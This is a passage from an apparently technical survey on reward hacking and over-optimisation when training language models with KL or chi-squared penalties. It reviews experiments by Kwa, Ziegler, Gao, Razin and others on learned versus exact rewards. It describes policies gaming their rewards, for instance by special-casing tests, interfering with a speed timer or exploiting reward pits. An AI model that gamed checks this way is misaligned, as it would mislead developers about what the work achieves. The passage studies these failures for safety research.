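The fixed share also holds only within one prompt. For example, the reference policy might be correct 50% of the time and cheat successfully 1% of the time on an easy prompt, but never be correct and cheat successfully 2% of the time on a hard one. Across the two prompts, 6% of accepted outputs are accepted errors. At the optimum for β = 0.25, that share rises to 36%, because the pass rate on the hard prompt rises from 2% to 53%, all of it cheating. A developer could therefore see many more accepted errors simply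 because training raised the pass rate on problems that the model cannot solve.

### Rewards with a heavy tail

In the example the trick could earn only so much. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask what the penalty guarantees when rare outputs can earn almost any amount. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.) They write the training reward as U = V + X, where V is the output's true value and X is an error. The results depend on how quickly large values become rare under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x, written F̄(x), falls more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

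e^(tx) · F̄(x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

Their first theorem is that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference distribution, some other distribution has an average reward as large as you like and a KL divergence as small as you like. To construct it, pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of exceeding t to c/t, leaving the proportions on each side of the threshold unchanged. The rare outputs each earn more than t, so they add at least about c to the average. The cost is roughly

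(c/t) · ln( (c/t) / F̄(t) ).

As t grows, c/t shrinks towards zero. The logarithm grows, but for a heavy tail it grows more slowly than t, so their product also approaches zero.

Suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³ for x above 1, and let c be 10. With a threshold of 1,000, 1% of the new policy's outputs get a reward above the threshold, and the average reward rises by about 15 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, the average rises by the same amount with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the chance of exceeding x were e^(−x) instead, the same change would add about 10 to the average and produce a KL divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

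A third theorem extends this result to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. The proof constructs a policy that raises the probability of every text above the threshold by the same factor. If the true value V is light-tailed, only the error produces extremely high rewards, and the second theorem shows that a tiny KL divergence cannot change the average of V much. The policy then earns an enormous reward but is about as useful as the model it started from. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

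The problem also appears in the closed-form solution, whose rescaling constant Z is the reference policy's average of exp(r/β). If the reward is heavy-tailed, that average is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

Kwa and colleagues' result shows that low-divergence jackpot policies exist, but they note that other policies also score highly, and that which kind training finds depends on its dynamics. They think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow without limit, in which case true value might grow too. They are more pessimistic about runs that cap the divergence, or adjust β to hold it at a target. They argue that once the reward is large, a policy under a cap gains more by making its hacks more extreme than it loses by letting its ordinary answers get worse.

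If the true value V and the error X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true value grows without bound as the KL penalty weight β shrinks to zero. More optimisation therefore eventually increases true value despite the errors.

This result depends on the errors being independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues give a small counterexample in which the true value, V, follows a standard normal distribution. Outputs with V between −1 and 1 receive a normally distributed error with a variance of 4, and all other outputs are scored without error. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so the proxy is unbiased, and its tails are light. Yet as the score threshold rises, the average true value of the outputs above it levels off at 1 instead of growing without limit, because nearly all the highest scores go to outputs inside that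 band with large positive errors. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but a high threshold favours outputs near the top of the band.) Errors in real tasks are seldom independent of quality. For example, when a program passes by special-casing its tests, its score is wrong because it doesn't solve the problem.

Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of the scores from two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random token strings with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a chat model with Starling. The scores looked roughly normal, and hence light-tailed, for the chat model's texts and for the smaller model on random strings. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched directly for strings that Starling scores highly. Using the best one in 1% of a policy's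 outputs would raise average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for more than 13 nats of divergence. They acknowledge that a stronger search might find a string that is easier to exploit.

If these reward models are typical, heavy tails do not explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. In their experiments, a KL penalty acted much like stopping training early. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the over-optimisation occurs because error and value are not independent, which measuring tails would not reveal.

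### Pass marks and stopwatch times

A bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, as Kwa and colleagues point out. If the reward is between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in average reward between a policy and the reference policy to at most √(KL/2), where KL is the policy's divergence from the reference in nats. At a divergence of 0.01 nats, the pass rate can change by at most about 7 percentage points. The same limit applies to the frequency of accepted errors and of any other behaviour.

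So a pass/fail verifier is safe from the jackpot problem, but the guarantee is very weak at the divergences where training accomplishes something. At 1.2 nats it allows a change of 77 points. In the worked example, the reward was bounded, yet accepted errors had quadrupled by the time the policy reached that divergence.

Some computed rewards have no upper bound. Suppose a policy is rewarded for the measured speed-up of a program. Genuine improvements earn between 1 and 2, but one in a million outputs from the reference policy interferes with the timer and appears to run 1,000 times faster. Even at β = 50, where the penalty is so strong that doubling a program's real speed makes it only 2% more likely, the optimal policy interferes with the timer more than 99% of the time. The heaviness of such a reward's tail depends on the timing code, and Kwa and colleagues measured only learned reward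 models. But if even one exploit of this size exists, the penalty won't prevent it at any usable β.

Rescaling the reward can help. If the reward is the logarithm of the speed-up and β is 1, the optimal policy multiplies each program's probability by its speed-up. Doubling a program's real speed then doubles its relative probability, and the timer trick appears in roughly one output in a thousand. At β = 0.25, the multiplier is the fourth power of the speed-up, and the trick dominates the outputs again. Clipping the reward is a blunter option, and researchers who train agents on Atari games commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1.

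Either change is meant to make training safer, but it can make an initially exact reward less faithful to the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so squeezing the agent's reward into a fixed range removes its incentive to seek enormous gains or avoid enormous losses, which may be what matters most to its owner. Likewise, a speed reward capped at 2 gives a program that is ten times faster no more reward than one that is twice as fast.

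### A penalty that rises faster

A different remedy keeps the reward and changes the penalty. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y) − 1.

If a policy moves all its probability onto a behaviour with base probability p, its chi-squared divergence from the base policy is 1/p − 1, while its KL divergence is −ln p. For a behaviour with a base probability of 1 in 22,000, the KL divergence is 10 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 22,000. The jackpot policy with a threshold of 1,000 has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

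*Correlated Proxies* derives a guarantee from this divergence that covers hand-written rewards as well as learned ones. It starts from how designers choose a proxy. They have some ordinary behaviour in mind, which the paper represents by a base policy, and on that behaviour the proxy and the true reward rise and fall together. Call the correlation between them ρ. Let σ_true and σ_proxy be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, and let "gain" mean improvement over the base policy. For any policy that does nothing the base policy never does,

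(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ].

The proof splits the standardised proxy into ρ times the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with that reward. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − ρ². Moving to a new policy can change the remainder's mean by at most its standard deviation times √χ², and the formula subtracts this worst case.

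In the verifier example with the pass/fail reward, ρ is 0.94, and the theorem guarantees that the optimal policy at β = 0.25 raises the rate of correct programs by at least 49 percentage points. The actual rise is 65 points. When the trick earns 3, ρ falls to 0.66 and the theorem guarantees only that the rate falls by no more than 20 points, which is very close to the actual fall. The theorem suggests subtracting λ√χ² from the proxy reward, with λ = σ_proxy√(1 − ρ²). Using this penalty here instead of the KL penalty gives an optimal policy with 70% correct programs and 30% tricks. No setting of the KL penalty gives more than 32% correct programs.

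To set λ this way, the designer has to estimate ρ by measuring the true reward on a sample of ordinary behaviour. For the verifier, checking a few hundred accepted programs by hand might be enough. But a one-in-a-million trick would almost never appear in such a sample, and the estimate of ρ would then be too high. The guarantee is also only a lower bound. *Correlated Proxies* constructs cases in which some policy beats the base policy on both rewards but no policy has a positive lower bound, so maximising the bound does not guarantee any improvement. And a policy that does something the base policy never does has infinite divergence, even if the new behaviour is good.

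The second change in *Correlated Proxies* is to have the penalty compare the policies' occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy visits each combination of state and action. The usual KL penalty compares the actions two policies would choose in the same state. The two comparisons are equivalent for a model that writes one answer and stops, but they can differ greatly over a long task. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* proves that for almost any penalty on actions alone, there is some task where a policy improves the penalised objective while doing worse than the base policy on the true reward.

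The experiments included three simulators with hand-written proxies. Each proxy is an exact reward for a narrower goal than the true one. The traffic proxy rewards average speed instead of short commutes, the pandemic proxy leaves out political costs, and the glucose proxy prioritises the price of insulin. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), with the traffic and glucose figures in thousands.

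| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
| Proxy, χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

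Every penalty avoided the collapse. In the glucose task, nearly all the difference between penalties came from applying them to occupancy instead of actions, and little came from using χ² instead of KL. In the pandemic task, no penalty produced a policy that performed nearly as well as the one trained on the true reward. These results use the best strength for each penalty, chosen using the true reward. A designer who had only the proxy couldn't tune the strength this way.

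A further experiment used language models, with a large reward model as the ground truth and a smaller one as the proxy. Policies trained with a χ² penalty scored 16.94 and those with a KL penalty 16.81, up from a base of 16.37. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between the KL runs. The experiment didn't include a policy trained on the large model's reward for comparison, because that reward could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

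Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, arrive at the same divergence while working on a different problem, in which a fixed set of human comparisons covers some kinds of output poorly. Their algorithm, χ²-preference optimisation, is a one-line change to DPO that replaces ln z with z + ln z, where z = π(y)/π_ref(y). This penalises the sum of a χ² and a KL divergence. The KL term is needed because under χ² alone the optimal policy can give some outputs zero probability, and the algebra behind DPO no longer holds. For a reward that ranges from 0 to R, the combined penalty allows any output to become at most about 1 + R/β times as likely as it was under π_ref, compared with exp(R/β) times under KL. With R = 3 and β = 0.25, these limits are about 13 and 163,000.

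Huang and colleagues prove that, with n comparisons, the trained policy falls short of any rival policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n). Here C, the rival's average of z, measures how well the data cover the rival. The corresponding bound for standard DPO depends on the worst-covered policy that the network could represent. The proof assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, that the network can represent the optimal policy, that the rewards implied by its policies have a limited range, and that β is tuned to the rival. The bound also grows exponentially with R, which Huang and colleagues regard as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model.

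All of this protects against errors in estimating a reward from too little data. A computed reward has no such errors, so that guarantee doesn't help. The cap on probabilities still applies, though, and would limit how often the policy uses a trick that earns a reward of 3.

Neither a KL penalty nor the combined penalty of Huang and colleagues would help with a hack that earns the same reward as an honest solution. Huang and colleagues cite a general formula from earlier work for the optimal policy under a broad family of penalties on z, which includes both. Here z is the ratio of an output's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy, and in the formula it depends only on the output's reward and a constant for the prompt. Two programs that both earn 1 therefore become more likely by the same factor, and hacks remain 1 in 11 of the programs that earn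 1 on that prompt. Lowering that share requires information the reward lacks, such as results from a stricter test suite or a person's judgement of which program does the job.

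## Experiments that compare the known reward with learned preferences

Several research groups have trained some policies on an exact reward and others on comparisons. Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2023 and used models that are small by today's standards. The policies trained on comparisons sometimes did better, even though anyone who can compute the reward can also generate the comparisons. The reason was usually that the people making the comparisons wanted something the reward did not measure, or that the reward learned from the comparisons was easier to train on.

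### Games and simulated robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. The true reward was the score in the games and a formula based on positions, distances and velocities in the robotics tasks. One group of agents trained on this reward. The others had no access to it and trained on a reward model instead, which was fitted to comparisons between one- to two-second clips of the agents' behaviour. The researchers kept collecting new comparisons as the agents changed. Some comparisons came from contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and others came from a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward.

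With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward in all eight robotics tasks. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, they did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The program's choices were based only on the true reward, so extra information can't explain the gain. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning that it gave the agents more useful rewards along the way. A model fitted to clips tends to reward any behaviour that high reward usually follows, so it can shape the reward without anyone intending it.

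People sometimes shaped the reward more deliberately. Enduro is a racing game in which the player has to pass other cars, which an agent acting at random rarely does. Agents trained on the score or on the program's comparisons learned slowly. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their choices beat the one trained on the score. On a four-legged robot called Ant, human comparisons worked much better than the program's, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips where the robot was standing upright. Ant's true reward already included a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

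The Enduro result is weaker evidence for human feedback than it looks. DQN, a different kind of learning algorithm, does about as well when trained on the score as the agent trained on human comparisons did. So the score contained enough information to play well, but the policy-gradient algorithm in this experiment did not learn from it as effectively. Each human-feedback result also comes from a single run, while the other curves average three runs for the games and five for the robots.

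On the remaining games, agents trained on comparisons mostly did as well as agents trained on the score, or worse. Agents trained on the program's comparisons came close to those trained on the score on BeamRider and Pong, caught up slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never caught up on Space Invaders and Breakout. Agents trained on human comparisons usually did about as well as those trained on the same number of comparisons from the program, or slightly worse. On Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

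Christiano and colleagues also adjusted the standard robot rewards in a way that favours human feedback. These rewards normally deduct points for large torques, the turning forces in the joints, but the researchers removed the deduction because people can't see torque in a video. For someone who wants to limit wear on the motors, the formula with the deduction is better than any number of human comparisons.

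The researchers also tested whether the form of the feedback mattered by fitting some reward models to the true total reward of each clip instead of to comparisons between clips. For the robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. For the games, where the rewards had been clipped to little more than their sign, neither form was consistently better. An exact number can therefore be harder to learn from than a ranking derived from it, at least when a network has to predict the number first.

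A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) reported less favourable results for human comparisons in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They used nine games, replaced the policy-gradient algorithm with a version of DQN, and started most agents from an expert's recorded play. Beamrider was the only game in which human comparisons beat comparisons generated from the score, and the researchers again suspect shaping there. In most games the two did about equally well, but human comparisons were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

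Ibarz and colleagues attribute much of this to shaping that went wrong. The contractors had instructions to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", where agents kept repeating fruitless behaviour instead of exploring. In Montezuma's Revenge, people also penalised dying, although the game's score does not. That game is unusually sensitive to labelling mistakes.

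A little algebra shows how a bonus for progress can be safe, and why casual human shaping offers no such assurance. Give every state s a potential Φ(s), a guess at how promising it is, and pay the agent Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. Over an episode with states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the payments add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If every episode starts in the same state and every final state has the same potential, each policy's total reward changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The agent gains nothing by going round in a circle, because it loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. People comparing short clips don't check that gains and losses cancel in this way. If they favour a step forward but don't penalise the step back equally, the agent can gain reward by going back and forth, which would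 produce the kind of behaviour seen in the reward pits. The targets in the boat race had the same flaw, although a program awarded the points.

A learned reward also has errors that the game score doesn't. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed, leaving performance much worse than in the original runs. Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar problem in Pong when they gathered all their comparisons at the start. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. Neither problem can arise when the agent trains on the same score researchers use to judge it. Collecting new comparisons during training also helped, because labellers could mark down a trick once the agent began to use it.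 Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen models.

### Two results about cheerful text

The sentiment task from the opening section produced two results that seem to conflict. In the first experiment, Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model with 124 million parameters, either directly on the classifier's score or on a reward model fitted to the choices of a simulated labeller, which always picked the highest-scoring continuation. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, the policy's classifier score was nearly as high as when it was trained directly on that score. In some runs, the reward model also sped up early training, as it had in the Atari and robotics experiments.

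This worked even though choices without noise don't show how much better one text is than another. It may have worked partly because the researchers adjusted β to keep the policy 8 nats from the reference policy. Doubling both β and every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the overall scale of the reward doesn't matter at a fixed divergence. The reward model only has to get the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards about right.

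In the second experiment, the researchers trained a larger model (774 million parameters) on choices made by people. Three labellers then compared continuations of each of 1,024 passages. The majority preferred the policy trained on 5,000 human choices to the original model 88% of the time, and to a policy trained on the classifier 77% of the time.

The two results are compatible because the experiments measured success differently. The first used the classifier to measure success, and training on a large sample of its labels worked nearly as well as training on the classifier itself. In the second, people judged the text, and training on 5,000 of their judgements worked better than training with unlimited access to a classifier that had learned from Amazon reviews. People were instructed to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive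 text as strongly negative. Training on product reviews would not necessarily teach a classifier to do either. For one passage, in which three people walk up to the counter of a police station, the constable smiles in all three sample continuations from the policy trained on human choices.

The 77% figure therefore shows that the classifier was an exact reward for a narrower task, not that comparisons are a better kind of signal than scores. If Ziegler and colleagues had used the classifier to pick the winners, the policy trained on it would presumably have won. They point out that their judges came from the same pool of workers who had supplied the training choices, which favours the policy trained on those choices. They call this kind of evaluation "perilous", because a policy can win by pleasing its labellers even if the labellers didn't judge what the researchers cared about.

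The two experiments don't show that real people teach more efficiently than a simulated labeller, because they measured success differently. The simulation needed at least 20,000 choices to bring the policy close to what direct training achieves. In the human experiment, 5,000 choices were enough, but the test was only which of two texts people liked better. The policy trained on 5,000 human choices won 48% of the time against one trained on 20,000, so the extra data made little visible difference.

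Both results depended on the KL penalty. Without it, the policy repeated words. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many outputs, made the samples more varied but no more readable. One contains "Love this ride instantly tightly", which sounds more like an excited review than a novel. The penalty therefore did more than keep the outputs varied.

The KL penalty keeps text fluent whatever the reward favours, so readable output from a penalised policy is poor evidence that the reward is right. Ziegler and colleagues learned this by accident when a code change flipped the sign of the reward in a run with human labellers. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language while it was optimised for low ratings. Because the labellers gave sexually explicit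 text very low ratings, the policy soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggest giving every labeller a way to stop a run.

### Summaries and the ROUGE score

ROUGE, a well-known automatic score for summaries, measures how many words and word sequences a summary shares with a human-written reference. A program can compute it exactly, and several groups trained summarisers on it in the years before 2020. Because ROUGE only measures shared wording, a false summary that uses nearly the same words as the reference can score higher than a good one that uses different words.

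Ziegler and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human choices between summaries. They compared them with a supervised model trained to imitate human-written summaries, and with a crude method that copies the first three sentences of the text. The table shows the average of three versions of ROUGE, and how often people preferred the policy trained on human choices over each alternative.

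| Source of summaries | ROUGE, Reddit | ROUGE, news | Policy preferred, Reddit | Policy preferred, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on human choices | 11.2 | 28.7 | – | – |
| Supervised model | 11.9 | 31.1 | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised model, then human choices | 12.5 | 31.6 | 80% | 74% |
| First three sentences | 11.8 | 31.6 | 45% | 40% |
| Human-written summaries | – | – | 96% | 84% |

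The policy trained on human choices has the lowest ROUGE scores in the table, but the labellers preferred it to both models that scored higher. Choosing between these models by ROUGE would therefore have selected one that the labellers liked less.

The policy learned mostly to copy. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news, although it was good at skipping greetings and other preamble. Copying made its summaries accurate. The researchers found no unsupported statements in 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model. But people also preferred copied text to summaries written by humans, which the researchers hadn't wanted. They think some labellers checked mainly for copying because it is a quick way to check accuracy.

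No policy in that experiment trained on ROUGE itself. Ziegler and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Paulus and colleagues, who did train on ROUGE and concluded that it can harm the quality of the summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) directly compares optimising ROUGE with optimising a learned reward, using a new set of more than 64,000 human comparisons that it describes as high-quality. People judged the summaries from the learned reward to be better. The models trained on the learned reward also beat the human-written reference summaries and much larger supervised models. On news articles, they did nearly as well as the human references, even though their training used only Reddit posts.

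This is good evidence against ROUGE as a training reward. It is much weaker evidence about exact rewards in general, since nobody claimed that overlap with one reference summary was all that readers wanted. The learned reward did better because it was closer to what readers wanted, and its success depended on how carefully people made the comparisons.

### When the same classifier supplies both signals

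The 2023 DPO paper reports an apparently stronger result, in which a policy trained on comparisons did better on the known reward than policies trained directly on it. The policies had to continue film reviews positively. A sentiment classifier defined the reward and labelled the training pairs. DPO trained on these pairs, while PPO trained on the classifier's score in one condition and on a reward model fitted to the pairs in another.

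The researchers made 22 training runs with different settings. Every 100 steps, they recorded each policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO had the highest reward at every divergence. It beat PPO trained on the true reward, even after the researchers improved PPO by normalising the rewards and tuning the settings.

The experiment compares DPO and PPO as optimisers, since DPO's advantage cannot have come from better information. The classifier produced every label, and the pairs recorded only which text scored higher, so DPO had less information about the reward than PPO. At any given divergence from the reference policy, no policy can earn a higher average reward than the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β). If PPO with the true reward fell below DPO at the same divergence, it had failed to reach a policy that scores higher under its own objective.

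Ziegler and colleagues had already measured such a shortfall on a sentiment task. They estimated the highest achievable score by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them. After two million training samples, PPO on the classifier's score was still well below that estimate, but further training closed most of the gap. The DPO result may therefore depend on how long and how well PPO was trained.

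Comparisons on human data give conflicting results. In the DPO paper, GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries of Reddit posts better than the reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with about 57% for PPO's. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. Two broader studies from 2024 found that PPO did better. Xu, Fu and colleagues, in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, tested tasks ranging from dialogue to code generation and found PPO ahead in every case. Ivison, Wang and colleagues, in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found that it outperformed DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. So someone who already has the true reward can't conclude from the 2023 experiment that converting it into preference pairs will help.

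### Accurate rewards that are slow to learn from

Three of these experiments hint that a learned reward can speed up the early part of training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on people knowing anything extra. It is based on reward variance, which for a prompt x is the variance of the reward r(x,y) over outputs y sampled from the current policy. This equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independent outputs, so it depends only on the size of the gaps between rewards. They contrast it with accuracy, the share of pairs of outputs that a reward puts in the right order, which ignores the size of those gaps.

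The policy-gradient formula shows why the gaps matter. Taking the average reward r̄ as the baseline, the gradient of the expected reward is the average of (r − r̄) ∇ ln π(y|x). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

‖∇E[r]‖ ≤ √Var(r) · √E‖∇ ln π(y|x)‖².

The second factor depends only on the policy. If the variance is close to zero, so is the gradient, even if the scores are correct. The KL penalty can't change the policy at the start of training either, because the policy then equals the reference policy, where the divergence is at its minimum and so has zero gradient.

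With a pass/fail verifier, a policy that passes with probability p has a reward variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the outputs pass and about 0.001 when one in a thousand does. In the second case, a batch of eight samples contains no pass 99% of the time, so even a verifier that makes no mistakes almost always returns the same score. Enduro was difficult for a similar reason. An agent that never overtakes a car gets no useful differences in score, but the contractors supplied those differences by favouring near misses.

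A small gradient at the start would not matter much if it grew quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't, because the higher derivatives of the objective shrink along with it. Their first theorem is that the time needed to raise the expected value of any reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3).

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The theorem covers the networks that language models use, but it assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

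Their second theorem shows that training on a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower than training on an almost completely inaccurate one. The slow reward ranks every output correctly but gives all the likely outputs nearly equal rewards. The fast reward gives one good output a much higher reward than everything else and ranks all the other outputs in the wrong order. With n possible outputs, the fast reward is right only about pairs that include the good output, which make up at most n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Its accuracy is therefore at most 2/n, or 0.2% for 1,000 outputs. Yet the policy quickly concentrates on the good output, in a time at most proportional to 1 divided by that output's starting probability.

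The third theorem is that no single reward works best for training every starting policy. A reward that singles out one good output works well if the starting policy sometimes produces that output, but hardly works if it almost never does. The proofs of the second and third theorems assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each output, and they show only that such rewards exist. Razin and colleagues stress that accurate rewards are not inherently bad for training, and that accuracy is still desirable because it usually makes reward hacking less likely.

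The researchers tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, served as the ground truth. They used it to label pairs of outputs, then fitted five proxy reward models to different mixtures of pairs from the policy's own outputs and pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses by other models. A sixth reward kept ArmoRM's ranking of the outputs but shrank the gaps between their scores. The researchers put all the rewards on a common scale and trained policies on each of them, and on ArmoRM directly, for six passes through the prompts.

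| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% of prompts with the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth with its gaps reduced | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
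| Ground truth (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

All five proxies had a higher variance than the ground truth, but none correctly ranked more than two thirds of the pairs of the policy's own outputs, compared with half for random guessing. In the first couple of passes, training on a proxy raised the ground-truth reward more than training on the ground truth did. Training on the reward with the reduced gaps, which ranked every pair correctly, raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate proxies.

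The proxy's advantage was temporary. As training continued, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner with a proxy, and in some cases reward hacking could make it fall. Policies trained on accurate rewards also tended to stay closer to the reference policy at the same level of ground-truth reward. A proxy may therefore be the better choice for a short run even when the true reward is available, but the case for it weakens as training goes on.

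High variance alone isn't enough to raise the ground-truth reward, because a reward model's errors add to the variance as well as real differences in quality. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models on publicly available reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the ground-truth reward did not rise to match. In the Pythia experiment, the average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain in ground-truth reward after one pass better than either did alone, with a correlation of 0.94 compared with 0.83 for variance. The 0.94 correlation is based on only a handful of reward functions, one of which the researchers had deliberately flattened.

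The ground truth here was itself a learned network, with smoother scores than a game or a test suite, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other exact rewards. The theorems do carry over, because they hold regardless of where the reward comes from. The remedy also doesn't have to involve human preferences. Multiplying every reward by 10 raises the variance a hundredfold, but it also magnifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples, and it did not change the results in preliminary tests. Razin and colleagues think it might help more if combined with better gradient estimates, for example from sampling more outputs per prompt. The slowness comes partly from the way policy-gradient methods use the reward. If a system instead samples N outputs and returns the one with the highest score, the size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter, and a perfectly accurate reward is always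 the best one to use.

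## Experiments that measure over-optimisation against a stand-in for the truth

To find out when a policy stopped improving, researchers have to measure its real quality at many points during training rather than compare finished policies. Gao and colleagues did this with the gold reward model described in the opening section, and much of the later work on over-optimisation reuses their design or their curves.

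### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's preference labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. During optimisation, they recorded the gold score and the KL divergence from the starting policy.

They optimised with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. The resulting divergence from the original model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 nats for n = 60,000.

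One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

Scores on a single question jump about, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. With d = √KL, Gao and colleagues fitted the average gold score R as

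best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

on a scale where the starting policy scores 0. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β the loss that builds up with distance. This β is a fitted number and has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient β of earlier sections, which was zero in nearly all of these runs. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

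The peak of the reinforcement learning curve is where its slope is zero:

α − β ln d − β = 0, so d = e^(α/β − 1) and R = βd.

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.8, where d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 (a KL divergence of d² ≈ 20 nats).

| KL (nats) | 1 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 148 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

The top of this curve is fairly flat, so missing the best stopping point by a few nats costs little. Beyond 148 nats, the policy is worse than the one it started from. (For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

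Kwa and colleagues' results imply that light-tailed noise independent of quality can't explain the fall in the gold score. When the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed, the real share of any gain in the proxy score is Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)). If the variances are equal, half of every gain is illusory, but the gold score still rises whenever the proxy score does. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was fitted to. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, a proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

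### What moves the peak

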